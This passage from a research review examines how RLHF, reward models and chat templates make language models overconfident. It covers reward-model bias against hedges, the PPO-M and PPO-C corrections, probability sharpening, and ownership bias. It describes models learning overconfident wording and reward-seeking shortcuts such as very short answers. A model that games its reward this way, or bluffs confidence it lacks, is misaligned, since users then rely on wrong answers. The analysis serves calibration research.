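Even a rater who cares only about usefulness has some reason to mark down badly placed hedges. In a user study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of adding hedges to an AI partner's messages. When the researchers hedged all of the incorrect messages and no others, people's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. When the system placed the hedges using its own estimate of uncertainty, 69% of them were on incorrect messages. Acceptance of the correct messages it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance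 of the incorrect messages it hedged fell by less, and that drop was not statistically significant.

A direct test of this bias would show raters the same answer in plain and hedged wording and ask which they prefer. Hosking and colleagues' hidden instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Wu and colleagues kept the content fixed but measured what readers believed rather than which answer they preferred.

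### How users respond to confident wording

The averages in the capital-city experiment combine phrases that people relied on at very different rates. They relied on "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I think it's" 44% and "Maybe it's" 16%. They relied on plain statements, which didn't mention confidence, 86% of the time, so a model can gain more trust by leaving out its confidence than by saying it is fairly sure.

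Zhou and colleagues then turned the task into a game of 50 rounds, with 25 new participants in each of three versions. In each round, participants saw a full answer, chose whether to rely on it, and learned whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half the answers were wrong.

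In the first version, right answers always had strengtheners and wrong ones always had hedges. Participants soon learned this and made the correct decision 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but had strengtheners, and the wording was accurate in the other 30 rounds. Participants decided correctly in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. In a third version, five early answers were right but hedged. This hurt early decisions more, with 66% correct, but participants then recovered fully, to 98%.

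Zhou and colleagues describe the early behaviour in the overconfident version as overreliance because participants relied on 81% of the answers with strengtheners when only 66% of those answers were right. Under the scoring rule, relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right gains about a third of a point on average, so participants with no other information would have done best to rely on all of these answers. The lasting drop in later rounds is better evidence of harm, although it comes from small groups and a game in which people got feedback every time.

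In Wu and colleagues' experiment on beliefs, plain answers moved people furthest. They also made people reverse their position significantly more often than hedged answers did, but strongly confident answers did not produce significantly more reversals than hedged ones. This went against the researchers' prediction that more confidence would produce more belief change. Readers moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of cases after a hedged answer, compared with 17.6% after a plain one. Strongly confident answers did not have this effect.

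People's response to hedges also depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them openings in both English and the other language. Reliance on strengtheners ranged from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese, with English at 66%. These rates are lower than in the earlier experiment, but people tended to rely on plain openings even more than on strengtheners.

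GPT-4o partly followed local habits. In Japanese, 59% of its confidence markers were hedges, while in English nearly all were moderate or strong. But the Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of marker, including hedges, in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges protected them less than an English reader might expect.

Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people relied on answers with strengtheners by the share of those answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gave a risk of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation leaves out how often the model uses strengtheners in each language, so it doesn't show that Japanese speakers accept more wrong answers overall. The difference in how people read hedges suggests a test of the raters' role. If Japanese-speaking raters penalize hedges less, models trained on their choices should hedge more than models trained the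 same way on English speakers' choices.

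## Reward models that favour stated confidence

A language model trained with RLHF will adapt to any bias in its reward model, including one the raters never had. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a bias in how reward models score stated confidence, corrected it, and checked whether the trained models became less overconfident.

### The same answer with a high and a low number

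The test used nearly 3,000 prompts from RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. The researchers added an instruction before each prompt to end the answer with a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They made two copies of the same answer, one ending in a random number from 7 to 10 and the other in a number from 0 to 3, and recorded which copy scored higher.

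The reward model ArmoRM preferred the high confidence score 2,884 times to 89 on chosen answers, which is reasonable because those answers are good. But it also preferred the high score 2,598 times to 374 on rejected answers. Tulu-2-dpo-7b is a chat model trained with DPO, and it can serve as a reward model because the change in an answer's probability during DPO works as a score. It leaned the same way but far less, by 1,780 to 1,205 on chosen answers and 1,755 to 1,222 on rejected ones.

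Confidence ratings could also change which answer scored higher. Without them, ArmoRM scored the chosen answer higher in 92% of pairs. When the chosen answer had a low confidence rating and the rejected answer a high one, the share fell to 41%. For tulu-2-dpo-7b, it fell from 75% to 64%.

Leng and colleagues tested 15 reward models, and all of them preferred high confidence scores on both chosen and rejected answers. But much of the effect depended on the instruction. When they removed it and kept the scores, ArmoRM's preference shrank to 1,736 high versus 1,098 low on chosen answers, and 1,510 versus 1,358 on rejected ones. They describe the results without the instruction as a subtler form of the same phenomenon, but one model, StableLM 2 12B Chat, preferred the low score on most answers in that test.

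Appended confidence scores also differ from ordinary wording. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain prompts asking for such scores, so reward models are unlikely to have learned to favour high scores directly from raters. The models may be generalising from what they learned about hedges. Or they may treat "Confidence: 2" as the writer's low rating of the answer, which would be reasonable because the instruction asks for confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness". A rejected answer is only the worse of two, so it may still be correct and deserve a high confidence score.

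Fein and colleagues' test of hedged wording avoids the problem of unfamiliar numbers. They also ran a version closer to the number test, with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They checked whether the label a reward model scored highest on the right answer correlated with whether the model had scored that answer above the wrong ones. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of their five reward models and 0.001 for the oldest. So the newer models' preference for high confidence depends somewhat, but not much, on whether they can recognize the right answer.

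### How a small bias grows

The formula that links reward scores to raters' choices is called the Bradley-Terry model. If p is the probability that answer A beats answer B, the gap in their scores is:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose hedged answers win 45.5% of their comparisons with plain ones, which is one way to read the nine-point difference that Zhou and colleagues found in preference data. The reward gap is then ln(0.455 / 0.545), or about −0.18.

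The reinforcement learning step looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

where π0 is the model before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. At the maximum, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π0(y)) must be equal for all answers y to the same prompt. If it were higher for one answer, shifting some probability to that answer would raise the total. Rearranging gives the optimum:

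π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The odds of a hedged answer therefore change by a factor of exp(−0.18/β). With β = 0.1, they fall to about a sixth of their original value, so a model that hedged 30% of its answers before training would hedge about 7% afterwards. With β = 1 it would still hedge 26%, and with β = 0.05 only about 1%. A preference that is barely visible in the raters' choices can nearly eliminate hedging if the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak.

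DPO has the same optimum in theory. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying all the rewards by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. If a reward model doubled the raters' bias and nothing else changed, it would square the factor for hedged answers, reducing it from a sixth to about a thirty-sixth.

The formula describes the result of training to completion, but real training stops earlier. Leng and colleagues trained for only one pass through about 20,000 prompts, although their β values of 0.01 and 0.05 would remove almost all hedging in this illustration. The illustration also assumes that hedged and plain answers have the same average reward apart from the effect of the hedge.

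A reward model that penalizes every hedge equally can still produce what looks like selective bluffing. Suppose a model hedges 90% of its answers to hard questions and 10% of its answers to easy ones, and training cuts the odds of hedging to a sixth of their original value on both. The model will then hedge about 60% of the hard answers and 2% of the easy ones, a drop of 30 percentage points on hard questions and 8 on easy ones. A test of the persuasion explanation should therefore compare changes in the odds of hedging as well as changes in percentage points.

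### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step.

The first method, PPO-M, corrects the reward model by training it further on pairs of answers from 12 public datasets. Each answer appears with both a high and a low confidence rating, and the training teaches the model to score chosen answers higher with the high rating and rejected answers higher with the low one. This requires no record of which answers are correct. Before the correction, the reward model for Llama 3 8B scored 6% of rejected answers higher with the low rating, and afterwards it did so for 62%. The share of chosen answers it scored higher with the high rating fell from 97% to 64%. It ranked answers without ratings about as well as before.

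The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

r = r̂ + w × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer with the confidence number removed, Δ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w sets the strength of the correction. The main experiments used w = 2.

Stating high confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above the running average and lowers it for one that scores below. Suppose the running average is 1 and an answer scores 2. If the model states a confidence of 9 out of 10, the reward is 2 + 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 2.8. If it states 2 out of 10, the reward is 1.4. For an answer that scores 0, a confidence of 9 gives −0.8 and a confidence of 2 gives 0.6.

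With w = 2, the formula simplifies to r = Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ), so the stated confidence multiplies the gap between the answer's score and the average. A model maximises its expected reward by stating 10 when its expected score is even slightly above average and 0 when it is below. The formula therefore doesn't encourage a model to state 7 when it has a 70% chance of being right, as a reward based on the Brier score would. The reward also depends on the reward model's score for the answer rather than on whether the answer is correct.

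### Results against ordinary PPO

The researchers started from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models that had gone through SFT but not RLHF. They tested the trained models on six sets of questions, including school mathematics, science exams and common misconceptions. The models answered either directly or after reasoning, then stated their confidence. The table shows the ECE of the stated confidence, with accuracy in brackets, averaged over the six sets.

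| Training | Llama, direct | Llama, reasoning | Mistral, direct | Mistral, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 (51%) | 0.35 (58%) | 0.40 (55%) | 0.34 (62%) |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 (54%) | 0.30 (64%) | 0.40 (56%) | 0.34 (63%) |
| PPO with confidence prompts, no correction | 0.46 (54%) | 0.35 (64%) | 0.41 (55%) | 0.33 (64%) |
| PPO-M | 0.37 (54%) | 0.26 (66%) | 0.33 (56%) | 0.27 (63%) |
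| PPO-C | 0.33 (54%) | 0.21 (66%) | 0.35 (55%) | 0.30 (64%) |

Both repairs reduced ECE in all four settings, and accuracy stayed within two points of ordinary PPO's. But the models remained very overconfident. Llama answered only about a tenth of the mathematics problems correctly when it had to answer directly, and its ECE on them was still above 0.8 after either repair.

The improvement came mostly from the models stating lower confidence overall, and they got only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC changed by less than 0.03 in three of the four settings and rose clearly only for Mistral with reasoning, from 0.56 to about 0.60. On the questions about misconceptions, the Llama model trained with ordinary PPO strongly favoured a confidence score of 10, and the one trained with PPO-M favoured 9.

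Strengthening the correction by raising w from 0.5 to 2 slightly lowered Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.03 to 7.87 out of 10. With ordinary PPO, Llama scored 8.00. Using both repairs together gave a worse ECE than using either alone. Leng and colleagues suspect this is because PPO-C removes the confidence numbers before scoring, while the corrected reward model had learned from answers that included them.

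### What a successful repair proves about the cause

The most informative comparison is between PPO-M and the third row of the table. Both used the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score, and differed only in the reward model. For direct answers, Llama's ECE was 0.46 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.37 with the corrected one. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias can change how much confidence a trained model states.

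Training with the uncorrected reward model seems to have pushed Llama's stated confidence almost to the maximum. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. For direct answers, the sum is 0.94 after SFT, 0.95 after ordinary PPO and nearly 1.00 in the third row. On two of the six sets, the AUROC was exactly 0.5, as it would be if the model gave a confidence of 10 every time. Mistral barely changed between ordinary PPO and the third row.

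It is much less clear that the same bias makes ordinary chat models overconfident. Ordinary PPO used no prompts that asked for confidence, and most RLHF presumably doesn't either, so the reward model had few stated confidence scores to favour. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO harmed calibration compared with SFT, but ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons. For Llama, ECE fell on average because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Their other evidence is plots for two publicly available pairs of models, in which stated confidence clusters more tightly at the top of the scale after preference training.

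The models were also very overconfident before they were trained with a reward model. Both repairs brought ECE below its level after SFT, so they removed some overconfidence that PPO had not caused. Lowering confidence will help any overconfident model, whatever the cause.

Preference training can evidently reduce stated overconfidence even when it isn't designed to. In tests of an extension of PPO-M to DPO, a DPO version of Mistral started with an average ECE of 0.40 for direct answers. The extended method lowered this to 0.26, but ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs, without the added confidence terms, also lowered it to 0.32. For Llama, the extra pairs alone barely changed ECE (0.50 to 0.49), while adding the confidence terms lowered it to 0.33.

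None of these experiments varied the raters. A researcher can also design a reward by hand to favour certainty, as *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) does by rewarding words such as "definitely". Such experiments can show how a model responds to a biased reward, but not whether raters' choices produce that bias.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested a correction that doesn't require retraining the reward model. They compared a reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. They used the average difference as a direction associated with hedging, and subtracted each answer's component along that direction before computing its score. The penalty for hedging a right answer, which had ranged from 9 to 31 points, became a penalty or bonus of less than 4 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench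 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

The correction also revealed a signal of the reward model's own uncertainty that the bias had hidden. On MMLU questions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had preferred the plain wording of the right answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. After the correction, it preferred the plain wording 65% of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and 34% of the time where it didn't. But Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on the corrected scores, and a correction that works on fixed answers may fail once a model learns to write answers that score well under it.

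Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure with a different correction. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with the same Skywork reward model, but subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token to discourage needlessly long answers. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65 and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the correction a success.

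Hedges take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them. Lamparth and colleagues call the general pattern reward bias substitution and analyse it with the same optimum as above. In a simple linear case, removing the reward for one trait shifts the average of another by −cov/β, where cov is the covariance of the two traits in the starting model's answers. If longer answers tend to sound less confident, the covariance of length and confidence is negative, so removing the reward for length raises confidence.

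The shift depends on the starting model, so the same corrected reward model can be harmful for one language model but not another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of a reward model on a fixed set of answers can rule this out in general. They surveyed 30 publications on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough information to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted.

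In the runs without a length penalty, training did not change stated confidence, its AUROC or TriviaQA accuracy, even though Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model strongly penalizes hedges. This is evidence that RLHF does not always increase confidence. However, the starting model was already a fully trained assistant, so earlier training may have removed most of the hedging that this reward model would have discouraged.

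*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that targets several biases at once, including those for length and confidence. The method changes only the reward model's final layer, which turns internal activations into a score, with separate edits for each new dataset. Across five reward models, it raised accuracy on three tests of bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Liu and colleagues also trained language models with an edited reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers for quality, unnecessary length and flattery, but not confidence, the trait that got worse when Lamparth and colleagues corrected for length.

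### Why vague answers can score well

Four reward models tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tended to prefer vague answers to specific ones, which is surprising if reward models dislike doubt. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing, in a vague version and a specific one of roughly equal length. The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs.

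Vagueness here means making many broad claims without detail. It differs from hedging, which lowers the confidence attached to a claim. "I think the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila" is hedged but specific, so the reader has a name to look up. "Vanuatu's capital plays an important role in the life of the country" expresses no doubt but is vague. A claim like this is almost bound to be true and gives the reader almost nothing to check.

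The two findings are compatible because a reward model can penalize open expressions of doubt without rewarding precise claims. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may go uncriticized in the training data because they are harder to prove false. That would fit the persuasion explanation, in which answers that raters can't easily check have an advantage.

The models' apparent preference for vague answers may have simpler explanations. Part of it may be a preference for lists. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of points under headings such as "Ongoing Challenges", and the models they tested preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time. The human judges of vagueness were also three of the researchers, who knew the subject and what they were testing. Ordinary raters may find a broad overview more impressive than these judges did.

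Another result from the same study supports the suspicion that a reward model can learn to penalise hedges that raters don't mind. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the answer with jargon was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people matched answers with and without jargon, people preferred the jargon only about 21% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. Jargon probably appeared alongside other qualities that raters liked, so the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself to some extent. They could learn to penalise hedges in the same way if hedges appeared alongside qualities that raters disliked.

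Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced reward models' preference for vague answers from about 61% to 38.5% by training them on extra pairs in which the vague, wordy or jargon-filled answer was always the rejected one. They didn't measure how this affected hedging. When a language model under pressure to avoid hedges doesn't know something, it can either state a specific guess as fact or make a claim too broad to be wrong. Making broad claims would reduce the number of hedges and might improve measured calibration, but it would give the user less information. To detect this, researchers would have to count the specific claims in an answer as well as its hedges.

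## Calibration of base models and their chat versions

Ordinary preference training rarely involves stated confidence scores, but every training step changes token probabilities. Comparing these probabilities in a base model and its chat version shows how far post-training shifts the model's confidence, but not which stage of post-training caused the shift.

### The first comparisons

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the large models gave each letter matched how often that option was right. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose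 that option too rarely.

In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues gave three sets of questions to a model that Anthropic had trained from these base models with RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on all three sets. The side-effect explanation predicts that a single temperature would work across question sets. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of calibration curves for only one RLHF recipe. The researchers also warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can correct.

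OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the calibration of two versions of a much stronger model on part of MMLU. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained version was significantly worse. The two versions had similar knowledge, with the base model averaging 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so it's unclear from the report whether RLHF or some other part of post-training worsened calibration.

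Calibration also varied widely among models of that period. On US medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

### Why base models are calibrated at all

Base models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) trace this to the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. This loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next.

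Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to one answer on each of a large group of two-answer questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds these improvements, and support this with partial proofs and experiments.

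To make the adjustment, a model must be able to predict its likely answer before it starts writing. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a mathematics problem that takes several steps. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly and makes no such prediction for models that reason first.

The experiments measured confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, often using another language model. Confidence was the share of answers in the largest group. They ran over 650 of these evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

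Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many of the chat versions were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned before answering mathematics problems. Their most common answer to the school-level problems was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts ended in other answers, which kept measured confidence low.

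In one comparison within the Mistral 7B family, the base model and a version with only SFT were better calibrated than a version with SFT and then DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. According to the theory, nothing in reward-based training protects calibration, but such training doesn't necessarily harm it.

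### How a reward can sharpen probabilities

The formula for the optimum of RLHF, π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β), shows how the harm could arise without any taste for confident wording. Take the base model as the starting model π0, and suppose that the reward rises with the log-probability the base model gave the answer:

r(y) = c · ln π0(y) + constant

The constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Since exp((c/β) · ln π0(y)) is π0(y) raised to the power c/β, the optimum becomes:

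π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + c/β)

Training has raised the base model's distribution to a power. If c is positive, the power is greater than 1, so likely answers gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) discusses this effect as a possible account of what reinforcement learning does to language models.

Suppose the base model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and sharpening raises each to the power of 2.5. The results are 0.279, 0.049 and 0.003, which rescale to about 84%, 15% and 1%. If the base model was calibrated, its top answer is right 60% of the time on questions like this. Sharpening doesn't change which answer is on top, so accuracy stays at 60% while confidence rises to 84%.

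Raters need only a slight preference to produce a power of 2.5. With β = 0.1, that power requires c = 0.15, so an answer to which the base model gives twice the probability of another scores 0.15 × ln 2, or about 0.10, higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose the more probable answer 52.6% of the time. Raters who prefer right answers could easily show such a preference, because a calibrated model's more probable answers are more often right.

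Sharpening also earns more reward. If the model in the example samples answers according to its probabilities, it is right 46% of the time before sharpening (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) and 55% afterwards. Always giving the most probable answer would do best, at 60%. Training of this kind changes an answer's probability from the chance that it is right to a measure of how often the model should give it.

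A temperature of 2.5 exactly undoes the change, because it raises the sharpened probabilities to the power 1/2.5, which restores 60/30/10. The same temperature worked for Anthropic's RLHF model, although this doesn't prove that the model's training followed this formula.

The derivation shows that token-probability confidence can rise by 24 points even if the model's knowledge doesn't change and training doesn't reward sounding sure. Under this side-effect explanation, raters' approval of correct answers causes the overconfidence, so a program that checks answers could have the same effect.

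### Where real models depart from pure sharpening

Post-training usually changes accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Pure sharpening cannot do this, so post-training must also change what the model knows or how well it uses its knowledge. Mittal and colleagues compared sharpening with training for correctness in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. When they rewarded correct answers, the model reached 66.9% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. When they instead rewarded answers to which the starting model assigned high probability, accuracy was 63.5% with early stopping but fell to 19.6% by the end of training. By then the model had come to give very short answers, which tend to have higher probabilities because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together.

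In free text, sharpening can also change which answer is most likely, because the reward applies to particular wordings. Suppose a model gives one answer 60%, split equally among three wordings, and a rival answer 40% in a single wording. Raising each wording's probability to the power 2.5 and renormalizing gives the rival about 65%. Applying a temperature to the totals for the two answers would not restore the original favourite.

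The direction of the effect isn't guaranteed either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the starting model and the responses used for comparison. If raters favoured unusual answers, c would be negative and training would flatten the distribution.

A single temperature cannot correct miscalibration that differs between subjects, and developers need labelled answers to the right kind of questions to fit the temperature, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence instead of labels to correct a post-trained model's confidence.

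Temperature scaling cannot correct some confidence values. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Temperature scaling raises each probability to a positive power, so when the recorded probability of every alternative is zero, it stays at zero, and the answer keeps a confidence of 1.0 whether it is right or wrong.

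A developer can apply temperature scaling only when reading off a confidence score, which leaves the answers unchanged, or while the model writes, which changes the answers too. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that applying it while the model writes usually raised the chance of at least one success in many attempts, but in some cases lowered the chance that a single attempt would succeed. The example has the same trade-off, since restoring 60/30/10 would cut the accuracy of randomly picked answers from 55% back to 46%.

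### Six open models, with and without the chat format

Chat models normally receive their input in a chat template, a format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier comparisons had tested chat models with the template and base models without it, so the template might have caused some of the difference in calibration. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the template's effect from the difference between the models by testing the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU. They ran the base versions without the template and the chat versions both with and without it.

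The table shows the ECE of the token probabilities for four of the models and the average for all six, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Base version | Chat version, no template | Chat version, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 (63%) | 0.118 (69%) | 0.167 (69%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 (74%) | 0.080 (79%) | 0.109 (79%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 (68%) | 0.240 (70%) | 0.242 (73%) |
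| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 (49%) | 0.384 (57%) | 0.421 (58%) |
| Average of six | 0.062 (68%) | 0.193 (72%) | 0.220 (73%) |

Post-training raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027. (The paper gives these rises as 13.1% and 2.74%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, the average ECE more than tripled.) Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause and the template a smaller one. That is true of the average and of the Qwen and Gemma models, but the two contributed almost equally for Llama 3.1 8B, and the template contributed slightly more for Llama 3.1 70B.

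The template's effect is hard to determine. The prompts differed in wording as well as format, because only the version with the template told the model to answer the question. The sample also seems to have been small. Of the 18 accuracy figures in the paper, 15 are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, or five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, a change of two or three hundredths in one model's ECE could be due to chance, although ECE changed in the same direction for all six models.

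The scale of the ECE figures also needs care, because the paper describes a calculation over all four options but the numbers fit one that counts only the chosen option. For Gemma 3 4B with the template, accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00, as they would under that calculation if the model put nearly all its probability on one option every time. If so, it was almost certain of every answer, though only 58% were right.

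Asking the models for their confidence didn't remove the gap. With the template, the chat versions had an average ECE of 0.29 by P(True), compared with 0.10 for the base versions. The figures were 0.61 and 0.39 for stated percentages, and 0.50 and 0.34 for phrases such as "somewhat high".

### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a chat model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, an effect the researchers call ownership bias. The difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases.

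The name is slightly misleading for the MMLU test. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers that appeared to be its own. The answer's position in the conversation raised the model's confidence. The wording may have contributed, since the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

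The bias also appeared on questions without listed options. On school mathematics problems, average confidence was 10 to 20 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on the method. Qwen3 30B showed almost no difference on these problems when it stated its confidence as a percentage or a phrase. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 points more confident in the answers labelled as its own.

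Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would produce the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat having given an answer as evidence for it. Another possibility is that models see many good assistant answers in chat training and learn to expect that whatever appears in the assistant's turn is right. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also can't show that post-training created the bias, because it compared only chat versions.

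The proposed remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This reduced ECE on average in every test, sometimes to the level of the base model or below. Much of the gain comes from lower confidence overall, as with the corrected reward models in Leng and colleagues' experiments. On MMLU, three-quarters of the inserted answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The extra confidence in the assistant's answers was largely unrelated to whether they were right.

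Ownership bias also doesn't fit the simplest side-effect account, because a uniform sharpening of probabilities would not depend on who appeared to give the answer. It isn't evidence of learned persuasion either, because the experiment didn't vary the raters or how easily a user could check the answer.

### Are stated numbers better than probabilities?

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), an influential earlier study, seems to contradict the poor results for stated confidence. It found that chat models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their probabilities. The researchers tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia, science questions and questions about common misconceptions. Token probabilities weren't available for many of the models, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share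 that agreed with the most common answer as an estimate of the model's probability.

The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4. For the last column, the model gave four guesses, each with a probability, and the researchers scored the guess with the highest probability.

| Questions | Sampled probability | After one temperature | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
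| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.334 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking models to state their confidence as a number improved calibration a lot on trivia but only modestly on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Gains on those two sets were larger when the models had to consider several answers, which also reduces overconfidence in people. However, Claude 1's stated confidence in a single guess was worse calibrated than its sampled probabilities on both SciQ and TruthfulQA. For Llama 2 on trivia, stating a number halved the ECE but made confidence a poorer guide to which answers to trust.

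Scaling with a single temperature only partly corrected the sampled probabilities, in contrast to Anthropic's 2022 result. The sampling method may be one reason. If all ten samples agree on a wrong answer, the recorded confidence is 100%, and temperature scaling can't lower it.

The two studies differ most in which answers the models rated. Tian and colleagues asked about a model's own best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, including the three wrong ones. A model that always says "80%" would look perfectly calibrated on a trivia set where 80% of its guesses are right, but its ECE would be 0.55 if it rated all four options, because only 25% of them are right. The models in the newer study behaved somewhat like this. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, its average confidence in the four added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the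 method, instead of 100%.

The older study used short open questions and mostly large commercial models, and it estimated probabilities from repeated samples. The newer one used multiple-choice questions and open models, some of them small, and read the probabilities directly from the model. The studies agree on the point that matters most here, since Tian and colleagues also found that the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B's chat version were generally worse calibrated than those of its base version.

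They also ran a test relevant to the remedy for ownership bias, showing ChatGPT its own guess as a "proposed answer" and asking whether it was true. On trivia, the ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.07 when ChatGPT stated a probability alongside its guess. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the 0.16 came from repeated true-or-false verdicts rather than stated probabilities. But presenting an answer as if it came from someone else evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration.

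## The Tülu 3 checkpoints: which training stage adds confident errors

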